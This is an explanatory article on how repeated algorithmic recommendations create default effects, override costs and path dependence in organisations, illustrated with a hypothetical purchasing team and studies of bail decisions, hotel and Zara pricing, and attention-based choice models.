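# Path dependence and default effects from repeated algorithmic recommendations in organisations

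## What a repeated recommendation is and how it differs from a single decision

An algorithmic recommendation is a proposal from a computer system that a person may decline. Hospitals use such recommendations in diagnosis, courts in decisions about release before trial, and companies in hiring and buying. Many of these systems handle the same kind of problem week after week. Over time, people can come to follow the recommendations by habit, departing from them only when they have a reason to. Behavioural economists study one aspect of this as the default effect, in which an option's share of choices rises because people get it unless they actively choose another. Scholars of organisations study another aspect as path dependence, in which earlier choices narrow later ones.

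### The terms, in one purchasing team

A hypothetical purchasing team places 200 similar orders for packaging a year. For each order, a system ranks 20 approved suppliers, and the buyer may choose any of them.

The ranking is based on predictions. A prediction is an estimate of what is likely, such as a 94 per cent chance that supplier A will deliver on time. A recommendation is an action, an option or a ranking that a system proposes and a person may decline; here it is the list with A at the top. Turning a prediction into a recommendation requires a further rule, which Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, write as a separate function that turns a model's score into a recommended decision. Somebody has to set that rule. If A is more punctual but costs 8 per cent more than B, their order in the ranking depends on how much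 the company will pay for punctuality, which even a perfectly accurate delivery forecast cannot determine.

A default is the option that results if the person does nothing further. An order form that goes out to supplier A at five o'clock unless the buyer stops it sets a default. A ranking alone has no default, because a buyer who reads it and does nothing more has ordered nothing. The order form is also close to being a decision rather than a recommendation. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), written to explain the EU's AI Act, class a recommendation as a decision once a system applies it automatically.

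An override is a decision that differs from the recommendation on the screen, as when the buyer picks the supplier ranked seventh instead of the one ranked first. Overrides are easy to count, but the count is easy to misread. In the model that Raji and Liu use, the decision-maker already leans towards a choice. If the recommendation matches that choice, nothing changes. If it differs, the person follows the recommendation with some probability. Suppose the team's buyers would have picked the top-ranked supplier on 120 of the 200 orders anyway, and they follow the ranking on three-quarters of the other 80. They then accept 180 recommendations and override 20, an acceptance rate of 90 per cent, but the ranking changed only 60 orders. Those 60 orders are the effect of the recommendation, which raised the top-ranked supplier's share of choices from 60 to 90 per cent. It would be a default effect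 if the share had risen because orders went to that supplier unless a buyer stopped them.

The override count also misses options the buyer never looked at. A consideration set is the group of options a person actually examines, out of all those the rules permit. If a buyer opens three supplier profiles and picks one, the consideration set for that order contains three suppliers, and the supplier ranked twelfth loses without anyone having judged it. US federal buying rules address this gap. FAR's *Subpart 16.5* (2026), a part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, sets a preference for giving indefinite-quantity contracts (which leave the exact amounts to later orders) to several suppliers at once. The contracting officer must then give each of those suppliers a fair opportunity on every order above a small-purchase threshold. The invented team has no such duty to its 20 eligible suppliers.

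### Path dependence in the strict sense

The idea of path dependence comes from the economics of technology. In the 1980s Paul David used it to explain why the QWERTY keyboard had stayed dominant even though, he argued, more efficient layouts existed. Brian Arthur then gave the idea a formal model. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) applied it to organisations in *Organizational Path Dependence*. They define a path as a "rigidified, potentially inefficient action pattern" that grows out of positive feedback and the unintended consequences of earlier decisions, though scholars disagree about whether inefficiency belongs in the definition.

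Sydow and colleagues divide the process into three phases. In preformation, people have a wide range of action. Old routines and house rules already influence what they do, but nobody can predict the outcome. For the purchasing team, this might be the first month with the system, when buyers check the ranking against their own experience and depart from it when they choose. Formation begins when some event sets off a self-reinforcing process. A dominant pattern emerges, the range of options shrinks, and going back gets harder with each round. In the last phase, lock-in, leaving the pattern has become very difficult or practically impossible, even if a better option exists. Newcomers adopt the pattern too. Sydow and colleagues think lock-in seldom means total rigidity inside an organisation. They compare it to a corridor, within which people vary the details but keep to the pattern. A buyer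 who sends every tenth order to supplier B may still be following the pattern.

Arthur thought of the event that starts a path as small, but Sydow and colleagues drop that requirement for organisations. One of their examples is the video-cassette market, where the decisive step in VHS's victory over Sony's Beta was an agreement that Matsushita deliberately sought with the major Hollywood studios. A large, carefully planned act, such as installing a ranking system, can therefore start a path even though nobody can foresee where the path will lead.

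Everything depends on the feedback. Past events influence every organisation, so if "history matters" were enough, every decision anywhere would be path dependent and the term would do no work. When Sydow and colleagues searched three leading journals for the years 1995 to 2008, they found more than eighty papers that referred to path dependence, and they judged that organisation researchers mostly used it as a broad label for any influence of the past. The loose usage survives in writing on AI. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes path dependencies as past decisions that disproportionately influence later ones, for example by raising the cost of one option, and reserves lock-in for the stricter case in which the alternatives become inaccessible. By that standard a supply contract with a heavy exit fee creates path dependence on the day someone signs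 it. By the standard of Sydow and colleagues it does not. The fee makes leaving expensive, but no more expensive after the fiftieth order than after the first. What they require is a self-reinforcing mechanism, a process in which each repetition of a pattern makes the next repetition more likely. They name four:

- Coordination: the more colleagues follow a rule, the easier it is to work with them by following it too.
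- Complementarity: practices that fit together yield more together than apart, so a choice that breaks the fit costs extra.
- Learning: people get faster and more reliable at what they do often, and would have to start from scratch with anything else.
- Adaptive expectations: people lean towards what they expect others to prefer.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies the same logic to people who hand work over to AI systems. Arthur described lock-in among competing technologies, and the paper extends that account to self-reinforcing social norms that leave the group worse off than it could have been.

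Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2020), in *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence*, restate the theory after a decade of criticism and call path-dependent development more the exception than the rule. A team that accepts 180 out of 200 recommendations may be doing so only because the ranking is good. Under the 2009 article's criteria, a researcher who claims path dependence has to show that the pattern persists even though a better alternative exists and the organisation is unable to take it up. The researcher also has to reconstruct the mechanism that keeps the pattern going, without which the claim fails, and look for the event that set it off.

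### One contract and 200 orders

Two companies can end up buying nearly everything from supplier A by different routes. In one, the head of purchasing decides to buy from A for three years. In the other, nobody makes that decision. A recommendation system lists A first on order after order, the buyers accept, and A ends up with nearly all of the year's 200 orders.

Both companies have a strategy, if strategy is what Mintzberg, in *Tracking Strategies*, takes it to be when he looks at what organisations have actually done: a pattern in a stream of actions. Mintzberg and Waters (1985), in *Of strategies, deliberate and emergent*, treat deliberate and emergent strategies as the two ends of a continuum, an emergent strategy being a pattern that nobody consciously intended. The contract lies near the deliberate end and the 200 acceptances near the emergent one. Installing the system was a deliberate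 choice, of course. Someone picked the software and decided how much price should count against punctuality. But that person approved a way of ranking suppliers. The concentration on A came later, and nobody approved it. (Had the company tilted the ranking towards a single supplier on purpose, to win volume discounts, the pattern would sit a good deal closer to the deliberate end.)

In the first company, the head of purchasing authorised the outcome by signing the contract. In the second, each buyer had authority over one order at a time. A buyer may well be able to approve a €5,000 order alone, but 200 such orders come to €1 million, which would need a director's approval in many companies. Nordic Procurement Enforcement's *Regular in nature or intended to be renewed* reproduces a provision from the 2004 European directive on public contracts, since replaced, that required public bodies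 to estimate the value of regular purchases from the successive contracts taken together. That rule covered how much a public body was buying, not whether anyone had meant to buy it all from one firm. A private purchasing team has no such rule unless it writes one.

The alternatives being compared also differ. Before signing for three years, a careful head of purchasing compares A with B and C over the whole period, including capacity, likely prices and what happens if A's factory burns down. A buyer with one order open compares A with whichever other suppliers seem worth checking for that order. When buying happens one order at a time, no one compares "A for nearly everything" with "A for half, and B and C for the rest", because each screen shows only one order. Some problems arise only from the orders taken together, such as dependence on a single firm, or rival suppliers who stop offering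 competitive quotes because they never win. A buyer can make a sensible comparison for each of two hundred orders and still miss these problems.

The contract usually leaves a file with the losing bids and some reasons for the choice. The orders leave a log, which is more detailed in one way because it can show every ranking and every response to it. The log won't contain a reason for concentrating orders on A, because nobody had one. If the company stored only the winning supplier's name and not the ranking the buyer saw, it can't count how often buyers overrode the recommendation.

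Whether a decision gets reviewed depends on its form. When a three-year contract expires, someone has to decide again. An accepted recommendation is complete once the order goes out, and the pattern that 200 of them form has no expiry date, so it gets reviewed only if a manager thinks to add up the year's orders.

The sequence of orders is formally much easier to reverse than the single contract. The first company must pay an exit fee or wait, while the second can send its next order to supplier B without asking anyone. If A's quality collapses in month two, the team without a contract has nearly 200 chances to react. Whether it uses them depends on whether any of the self-reinforcing mechanisms has set in. If the buyers have spent a year learning A's catalogue and delivery codes, B starts at a disadvantage even though no contract ties the team to A. Sydow and colleagues doubt that managers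 can end such a pattern simply by ordering people to stop, since the order leaves the mechanism running. They argue that breaking a path requires, at minimum, restoring an effective choice, with at least one better alternative that people could really take.

### Why one decision reveals little about a sequence

Suppose the company tests the ranking before adopting it. Each buyer handles one order with the ranking and one without, and the orders with it come out 3 per cent cheaper. Multiplying that saving by 200 works only if order 150 resembles order 1. It probably will not, because by then the buyer trusts the system more or less than at the start, and may have stopped opening the other profiles.

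Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, separate the effect of first exposure to an algorithm from the additional effect of long exposure. One can be helpful and the other harmful. A tool that helps at first may lose its benefit as people stop checking it or start ignoring it, and one that does harm in the first week may become useful once its users learn its weak spots. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in their review, only 51 dealt with such changes. Their own framework is also narrower than a purchasing team would need. It assumes that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial, which is false if the software learns from the team's orders. It also assumes that one person's decisions do not depend on what colleagues see, which is false if buyers copy each other.

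Mixing cases with and without a recommendation does not solve the problem either. In a trial by Imai and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin, one judge saw a computer-generated risk score for defendants in even-numbered cases and no score in odd-numbered ones. Raji and Liu object that this design treats the cases as independent, when a judge's willingness to follow the score may depend on how often scores appear. In their simplest example, a person follows recommendations only if more than 60 per cent of earlier cases carried one. That person would ignore every recommendation in a trial that gave one on every second case, so the trial would find no effect, but would follow them all if every case carried one. The trial would accurately measure the half-implemented system but provide no useful evidence about the full one. Real people are surely less abrupt than this model. Wang and Baiocchi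 note that Imai and colleagues tested for influence from one case to the next and found no evidence of it, but concede that the test may have been too weak to detect it.

*'Good Nudge Lullaby'* (de Haan and Linde, 2018) provides laboratory evidence that earlier defaults change later choices. *Default options can lead to poorer choices* (2017), a summary from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), describes the experiment. Participants repeatedly chose among six options in a task hard enough that the best one was not obvious. The default was always the best option for one group and random for the other. After 25 rounds, the good defaults became random too. Participants quickly noticed the change, and many stopped taking the default, but the group used to good defaults still chose worse than the control group. An experimenter who stopped before the switch would have seen people almost always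 taking a good default and would have had good reason to recommend such defaults, because the harm appeared only later. A laboratory task cannot show how large that harm would be for buyers who deal with real suppliers and can talk to colleagues.

### What narrows when nothing is forbidden

The purchasing team's approved list has the same 20 suppliers in December as in January, and a buyer can choose any of them for any order. If the team's options have "narrowed", the word must therefore refer to behaviour. It covers two changes: buyers examine fewer of the permitted suppliers, so the consideration set shrinks, and a larger share of orders goes to fewer of them, so choices become more concentrated.

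Concentrated orders and a shrunken consideration set often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A buyer might study all 20 suppliers every time and still send 190 orders to A because A is the best. Another buyer might look only at the top three suppliers but still spread orders widely because the top three change so much from order to order. Narrowing also requires a change over time, so a team that bought nearly everything from A before the system arrived, and still does, has not narrowed.

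The measured effect on variety also depends on whether one counts each person's choices or the whole group's. *Social Physics* (2026) describes a "diversity paradox" in recommendation systems, in which each person's choices become more varied while the population's become less so. The same can happen in a purchasing team. Suppose ten buyers each relied on two familiar suppliers, with no overlap, so that together they used all 20 approved suppliers. Once the system ranks the suppliers, every buyer orders from the same five. Each buyer now uses more than twice as many suppliers as before, but the other 15 receive no orders.

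## Why accepting a recommendation costs less than departing from it

A buyer ordering cartons sees supplier A at the top of the ranking but suspects that supplier B would be slightly better this time. Accepting A takes one click. Choosing B means opening another profile, typing a reason and answering for the choice if B delivers late. The cost of departing is the effort, explanation or exposure to blame that a person bears for choosing something other than the recommendation. The buyer will choose B only if it seems better by enough to outweigh that cost.

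### Effort, endorsement, reference points and blame

Most of the research is about defaults in the strict sense, not recommendations. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) draws on earlier work by Dinner and colleagues for three explanations of why people keep a default. The simplest is that it saves them the effort of switching, and often of comparing options, because they may check only whether the preselected option is good enough. How much effort they save depends on how the default is designed. Chile, for example, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement.

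People also take a default as advice. If the form's designer preselected A, a buyer may infer that the designer knows something about A. This effect depends on trust, and a default can lose much of its force when people suspect that the designer's aims differ from their own. A ranking makes the endorsement explicit, since its purpose is to recommend. Unlike the other explanations, endorsement involves a change in what the buyer believes about A, and following good advice is sensible even when departing from it would be just as easy.

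A preselected option can also become the reference point against which people judge the alternatives. Psychologists have found that people weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size, which is called loss aversion. Suppose option B is €40 cheaper than option A but a day slower. If A is preselected, a buyer sees switching to B as gaining €40 and losing a day, and the lost day counts for more. The same buyer might well stay with B if it were preselected, because switching to A would then mean losing €40 to gain a day.

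Employees who depart from a recommendation may also be blamed if things go badly. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives the example of a manager whose new hire performs badly. The manager can explain the hire more easily if every assessment was favourable than if an algorithm had advised against it. A manager who wrongly rejects an applicant on the algorithm's advice runs little risk of blame, because nobody learns how well that applicant would have done.

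### How large default effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. People chose an option more often when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in, by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies with a yes-or-no choice, the difference was about 27 percentage points. The analysis compared opposite defaults and left out forms that make people choose for themselves, so the difference between a preselected supplier and an empty box is probably smaller.

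The results varied widely. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a significant positive effect, ten showed no significant effect, and in two, significantly fewer people chose the option when it was the default. Sampling error accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation. Defaults worked better in consumer choices and less well in environmental ones.

To find out why, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score each study on how strongly its design was likely to involve endorsement, ease and endowment (their term for the reference-point explanation). Studies that scored higher on endorsement or endowment had larger effects, but ease made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence against effort as an explanation, because researchers had seldom varied how hard it was to opt out, and almost none of the studies included anything like Chile's notarised statement. The scores were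 also informed guesses about what participants were thinking, and the endowment result weakened under a more conservative statistical method.

Researchers tend to publish successes more readily than failures, which can inflate an average. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign of this. If anything, their check suggested that some large effects were missing. Later work on nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any, gives more reason for doubt. Defaults are one kind of nudge. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and reduced the average to 0.04. For nudges that alter the structure of a choice, the group that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a range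 from 0.00 to 0.43, too wide to establish whether the average effect was above zero. Maier and colleagues did not estimate defaults separately, so their correction does not replace the figure of 0.68, but it does give reason to doubt it.

The correction has critics too. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) traces the near-zero average to an assumption that true effects spread evenly on both sides of their mean. Because 91 per cent of the observed effects are positive, that assumption implies many unpublished negative results. These may exist, but the data are also consistent with most nudges doing little, a few doing a lot and hardly any backfiring. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, argues that both averages are meaningless because they combine studies of different things.

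The spread is more useful to the purchasing team than any of the averages, because a default on its order form could shift a large share of orders or almost none. Time pressure may be part of the reason. White (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, reports that the default had little or no advantage when people had longer to decide, so the same form might sway a buyer in a hurry but not one with more time.

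### How the cost of departing hides what people know

McLaughlin and Spiess model a person who sees a recommendation and then chooses between a safe action and a risky one. Their main example is a judge who can jail a defendant (safe) or release them (risky). The best decision would combine what the algorithm has learned from many past cases with information the judge has but the algorithm lacks, such as how the defendant answers questions in court.

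The same model applies to the buyer. Suppose supplier A is safe and supplier B is cheaper but may deliver late. If B would have been on time, choosing A wastes €100. If B is late, choosing B costs the company €300. After seeing the ranking, the buyer estimates the probability *p* that B will be late. B is the better choice for the company when 300*p* is less than 100(1 − *p*), which is when *p* is below 25 per cent.

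Now suppose the system recommends A, and a late delivery from B would also earn the buyer a reprimand that the buyer would pay €400 to avoid. A late delivery from B now costs the buyer the equivalent of €700, so the buyer chooses B only if 700*p* is no more than 100(1 − *p*). The highest acceptable *p* falls to 12.5 per cent. In general, it falls from *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂) to *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ), where *c*₁ is the cost of needless caution, *c*₂ is the cost of a risk that fails, and Δ is the extra personal loss if the buyer took that risk against the recommendation.

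Suppose a buyer has visited B's new plant and puts the chance of a late delivery at 20 per cent. Choosing B would save the company €20 on average, because it carries an 80 per cent chance of gaining €100 and a 20 per cent chance of losing €300. The buyer orders from A anyway. The log records an acceptance, as it would for a buyer who thought B hopeless, and nobody else in the company benefits from the visit.

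McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as Δ grows, people follow the recommendation at least as often, and the organisation does no better and usually worse. A recommendation can even do more harm than good when the person knows far more than the algorithm but follows it anyway because they fear the consequences of departing from it.

Δ can come from loss aversion as well as from blame, and the formula is the same. If the recommended action is the reference point and losses weigh λ times as much as gains, then Δ = (λ − 1)*c*₂. If λ is 2, a late delivery from B weighs twice as much in the buyer's mind when the system recommended A. A company could therefore promise never to punish a failed override and still see too few overrides.

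This assumes the buyer and the company agree about the underlying costs. If they don't, a penalty for departing can improve decisions, as McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge. A buyer who favours B because its sales representative is an old friend might serve the company better by following the ranking.

### A worked example in euros

In the main version of the model, people incur the extra loss only when departing from the recommendation turns out badly. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a version in which every departure adds the same loss, such as the effort of filling in a form, which simplifies the arithmetic.

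Suppose that on each of the 200 orders, the company's gain from choosing the best alternative instead of the recommended supplier is equally likely to be any value between −€100 and +€100. The buyer knows the gain and, if departing cost nothing, would override the recommendation whenever it was above zero, which is half the time. If departing costs the buyer the equivalent of €60, only gains above €60 are worth pursuing, and these arise on 20 per cent of orders. The company misses out on the gains between €0 and €60, which arise on 30 per cent of orders and average €30. This loss averages €9 across all orders, or €1,800 a year.

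| Cost of departing | Override rate | Gain forgone per order | Gain forgone per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 50% | €0 | €0 |
| €30 | 35% | €2.25 | €450 |
| €60 | 20% | €9 | €1,800 |
| €90 | 5% | €20.25 | €4,050 |

Doubling the cost from €30 to €60 quadruples the loss, because a higher cost blocks more departures and the additional ones are more valuable. A small cost does little damage because it mostly stops buyers from switching when the two suppliers are almost equally good.

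When departing from a recommendation costs €60, the team accepts 160 of its 200 recommendations. On 100 of those orders the buyer thought the recommended supplier was the best choice, and on the other 60 the buyer knew of a better one. A manager who sees an 80 per cent acceptance rate cannot tell the two groups apart and may greatly overestimate how often the buyers agree with the ranking.

Whether this is a problem for the company depends on what makes up the €60. If it is all fear of blame, the company saves nothing when the buyer skips a departure, and it loses the full €9 per order. If it is all working time, which the company pays for, each skipped departure saves €60. With 30 per cent of orders affected, the saving averages €18 per order, twice what the company forgoes, so accepting the recommendation was the right decision. The real cost is probably a mixture. If €20 is time and €40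 is fear of blame, a departure is worthwhile for the company when the gain exceeds €20. The company then loses €4 per order, or €800 a year, because fear of blame prevents some worthwhile departures.

The override rate is 20 per cent in all three cases. To work out whether that is too low, a company has to know why departing is costly, who bears the cost, and how good its buyers' judgement is. The example assumes that buyers estimate every gain correctly. If they often misjudge B, a cost that discourages some overrides may save money.

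Some of the time needed to depart from a recommendation may be avoidable. If a buyer needs an hour to depart from the ranking because the software hides the other 19 profiles behind several menus, the company does lose that hour, but it could reduce the loss by changing the software.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

Organisations usually introduce a prediction and a recommendation together, which makes it hard to tell how much each influences people. Kentucky introduced the prediction first. Judges setting bail could already hear a defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high), which court staff calculated from a checklist of points. In June 2011 a law added a recommendation that judges should not demand money for release if the risk level was low or moderate. Staff still calculated the risk level in the same way. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*,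 used this sequence to isolate the effect of the recommendation in about 131,000 cases from 2011 to 2013.

The state recommended bail without money in 90 per cent of cases, although judges had previously set it in only 32 per cent. High-risk cases, which carried no recommendation under the law, served as a comparison group. Relative to that group, lenient decisions in low- and moderate-risk cases rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31 per cent, an increase of about half.

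Albright then compared cases close to the line between moderate risk (up to 13 points) and high risk (14 points or more). After the law took effect, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Some of that gap was unrelated to the recommendation, because the two groups also had different risk labels and prior convictions. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, and subtracting that leaves 6.2 percentage points.

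The law also obliged judges to consider the risk level, which Albright estimated they had used in about 80 per cent of cases before the reform. After allowing for the other 20 per cent, the estimated effect of the recommendation is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Judges gave lenient bail in 16 per cent of cases just above the line, so the recommendation increased lenient decisions in these marginal cases by roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

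The effort of overriding a recommendation is unlikely to explain so large a change. Judges made bail decisions over the phone and could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the court officer, such as "flight risk". New information about the defendant doesn't explain the change either. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent, among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors and whom any judge could already see were low-risk.

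Albright's preferred explanation is liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature that set the recommendation. Departing from it may expose an official to more blame. After a defendant on low bail committed a lethal crime in Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

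The Kentucky results are consistent with this account, but Albright did not measure how much judges feared blame. Two of the other explanations also fit: judges may have taken the law as an authoritative endorsement of leniency, or they may have begun to treat release without money bail as the norm and any exception as needing justification. The study does show that a recommendation can change decisions even when the prediction behind it stays the same and overriding it takes seconds.

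The effect may not have lasted. Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same reform, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that the changes in bail-setting eroded as judges returned to their previous habits. Albright's estimate for marginal cases pools the two years after the law, so it cannot show whether the effect was fading. If it was, whatever discouraged judges from departing from the recommendations was too weak, or weakened too quickly, to sustain the new pattern.

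Albright also cites David Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by 50 per cent after the agency's risk assessment stopped recommending release. The drop is similar in size to the effect in Kentucky, but the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so the drop cannot be attributed to the recommendations alone.

### When doing nothing keeps the old choice

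Unlike a Kentucky judge, who had to make some decision about every defendant, a hotel manager can leave yesterday's price in place. In *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023) studied nine hotels whose managers received recommended prices from an outside company's algorithm. Their data covered about 14 months and nearly six million daily observations, each for one type of room on one arrival date.

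The managers had three options, which took different amounts of effort. Doing nothing kept the old price. Accepting a set of recommendations took one click. To enter their own price, managers had to open another screen and type in each figure by hand.

In the third of the data where the old price had matched the earlier recommendation, managers who changed a price copied the new recommendation exactly in 84 per cent of cases. The share rose to 95 per cent when the recommended price had moved by more than 10 per cent. In the full data, the shares were 66.5 and 86 per cent. An exact match is stronger evidence of copying for room prices than for the purchasing team's choice of supplier. A manager who worked out a price independently would seldom arrive at exactly the recommended figure, but a buyer could easily pick the top-ranked supplier without looking at the ranking.

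Managers changed the price of a given room and date only about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about every seven days. On a typical day, even when the recommendation had moved by more than 10 per cent, managers updated only about 14 per cent of the prices. The averages imply that, out of 1,000 such prices, managers would copy the recommendation for about 136, enter their own figure for about seven and leave 857 unchanged.

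The default in these hotels was thus the old price, which had a much greater advantage than the recommendation. The recommendation had an advantage only once a manager had decided to change the price, because copying it was the easiest way to do so. On most days managers left the algorithm's latest recommendation unused, so the 84 per cent figure alone exaggerates its influence over them.

The same could happen in the purchasing team if its order form opened with last month's supplier already filled in. As long as the system also ranked that supplier first, nobody could tell whether buyers were following the ranking or leaving the form unchanged. If a new supplier took the top spot, only the buyers who follow the ranking would switch.

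Managers' reluctance to act also gives the software company a reason to exaggerate its recommendations. If managers look at prices only when a large change seems necessary, overstating the change may prompt them to look sooner. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the recommendations overstate the algorithm's own information about the best price by about 20 per cent, with estimates for individual hotels ranging from 5 to 50 per cent. They had no access to the algorithm, so they inferred this from a model of how managers behave. Part of their evidence is that when managers entered their own prices, they moved them by an average of only 0.72 per cent for every 1 per cent change in the recommendation, as if they were discounting it.

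Garcia and colleagues used the same model to estimate the effect of letting the algorithm set the hotels' prices directly. The managers' decisions reduced the expected loss from wrong prices by only 1 to 2 per cent, compared with never changing a price. Full delegation would reduce it by 4 to 36 per cent, depending on the hotel, even though it would discard whatever the managers knew. About 80 per cent of the improvement would come from changing prices more often. These simulated results depend on the model's explanation of why managers leave prices alone. If some managers held prices steady to avoid annoying regular guests, for example, the true benefit of delegation would be smaller. Still, the estimates suggest that these hotels lost more by leaving prices unchanged than by copying recommendations uncritically.

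### When busy people depart more often

Many managers at the fashion retailer Zara followed a system's price recommendations less when they had more to do, the opposite of what would be expected if following them saved effort. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) studied the managers who set Zara's clearance prices for whole countries. Each week the system recommended a price for every category of goods to maximise revenue, and managers could override it. The system had raised clearance revenue by 5.8 per cent in a pilot test, and the managers' bonuses depended on revenue. Even so, in the winter 2010 sales, managers followed the recommendation in only 61.0 per cent of cases in countries where Zara owned the stores, and in 46.4 per cent in countries with franchised stores.

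Each additional price that managers of Zara's own stores had to set was associated with a 6.8 per cent increase in the probability of departing from the recommendation. Managers with more prices to set also made larger departures.

The managers' old method of pricing helps to explain why they departed from the recommendations. Before the system arrived, they cut a price when stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the season, or when they wanted to merge two price categories. Company rules did not allow merged categories to separate again, so each merger left one fewer price to set every week until the sales ended. An overworked manager could therefore save effort over the season by rejecting a recommendation and cutting a price to merge two categories. The managers' choices were consistent with this, as the median recommendation was to leave a price unchanged, while the median decision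 was to cut it by nearly 20 per cent.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca interpret the Zara managers' behaviour as status quo bias, in this case an attachment to a familiar way of deciding. The managers had to override the system to keep deciding that way, whereas the hotels' old prices stayed in place if nobody acted. A heavy workload can make people more likely to keep either kind of status quo.

Saved effort cannot be the whole explanation, because managers of franchised stores had the same pricing rules but showed a weak tendency in the other direction, following the system more often when they had more prices to set. The study also observed ordinary work and did not randomly assign workloads, so categories with many prices may have differed in other ways.

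Zara later tried to change what managers paid attention to. The screens had always displayed stock and speed of sales prominently, and the company added the revenue measure that the system was designed to maximise. Adding the measure alone made no significant difference, but after Zara also gave managers a reference value to judge it against, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often.

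## How rankings decide which options are looked at

In the example of the €60 cost, the buyer knew on every order how the best alternative compared with the recommended supplier. A buyer who opens only three of the 20 profiles cannot know that. Making it easier to depart from the ranking would not help the other 17 suppliers, because the buyer has no reason to think of them.

### Noticing first, choosing second

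Economists and marketing researchers often divide a choice into two stages: a person first forms a consideration set and then picks the best option in it. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, turned this account into a formula. Each option *a* has its own probability of being noticed, γ(*a*), which they call its attention parameter. The person has a consistent order of preference and takes the best option they have noticed. They therefore choose *a* when they notice it and miss everything they would have liked better:

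P(choose *a*) = γ(*a*) × the product of (1 − γ(*b*)) over every option *b* that the person prefers to *a*

If the person notices nothing, the default results. A shopper leaves the shop, for instance, or a voter stays at home.

Suppose a buyer who studied suppliers A, B and C would like B best, then A, then C. A is at the top of the screen, so the buyer notices it on 90 per cent of orders, compared with 50 per cent for C and 30 per cent for B. The buyer picks B whenever they notice it, on 30 per cent of orders. They pick A when they notice it and miss B, which happens on 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent, of orders. They pick C only when they notice it and miss both of the others, on 3.5 per cent of orders, and they notice none of the three on the remaining 3.5 per cent. Over 200 orders, A gets 126 and B gets 60, although the buyer would choose B over A whenever they noticed both.

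Manzini and Mariotti show that changes to the list reveal more about a buyer's preferences than order totals do. From the totals alone, a manager would wrongly conclude that the buyer prefers A. If the company removes C, A's share stays at 63 per cent, because the buyer never picks C after noticing A. If it removes B, A's share rises to 90 per cent. In this model an option gains share only when a better one is removed, so the buyer must prefer B to A.

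Supplier A can fall behind supplier B in its total share of orders even if the buyer's preferences stay the same. Suppose the company adds supplier D, which the buyer likes less than B but more than A and notices on 60 per cent of orders. B keeps its 30 per cent, but A falls to 25 per cent because the buyer now chooses A only when they notice neither B nor D.

The company can also work out the attention parameters from how often the buyer picks nobody. If it offers only A and B, the buyer misses both on 7 per cent of orders (0.1 × 0.7). The figure is 5 per cent with A and C, and 35 per cent with B and C. Multiplying the first two figures, dividing by the third and taking the square root gives 0.1, the probability of missing A. Few companies vary their lists enough to try this.

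The formula treats each option's attention parameter as fixed, whatever else is on the list. Manzini and Mariotti call this a natural starting point and cite supporting evidence from research on brands. This assumption fits a ranked list less well, because a supplier's chance of being noticed depends on its position, which depends on how the other suppliers score.

### Reading down the list

In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell and Taylor (2008) altered the order of results on a major search engine and compared several explanations of how people's clicks changed. The best explanation for the early ranks was a cascade model, in which people read from the top and leave as soon as they find something worthwhile. Two simple explanations fitted poorly: that attention fades steadily down the page, and that some people click on the first result whatever it is.

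In the cascade model, the probability that someone clicks on a result is the probability that it is good enough multiplied by the probability that nothing above it was. Manzini and Mariotti's formula has the same form, except that an option loses to better options the person noticed, rather than to any acceptable option placed higher. In the cascade model, an adequate supplier in second place can therefore win an order over an excellent one in sixth.

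In a simplified version, suppose the buyer moves on from each supplier to the next with probability 0.7. The buyer reaches the fifth supplier only by moving on four times, which happens on 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent, of orders.

| Place in the ranking | Share of orders on which the buyer sees the supplier | Orders a year, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 200 |
| 2 | 70% | 140 |
| 3 | 49% | 98 |
| 5 | 24% | 48 |
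| 10 | 4% | 8 |
| 20 | 0.1% | fewer than 1 |

The average consideration set contains 3.3 suppliers. The result depends heavily on the invented figure of 0.7. The buyer would see the fifth supplier on 82 orders a year if the figure were 0.8, and on only 26 if it were 0.6.

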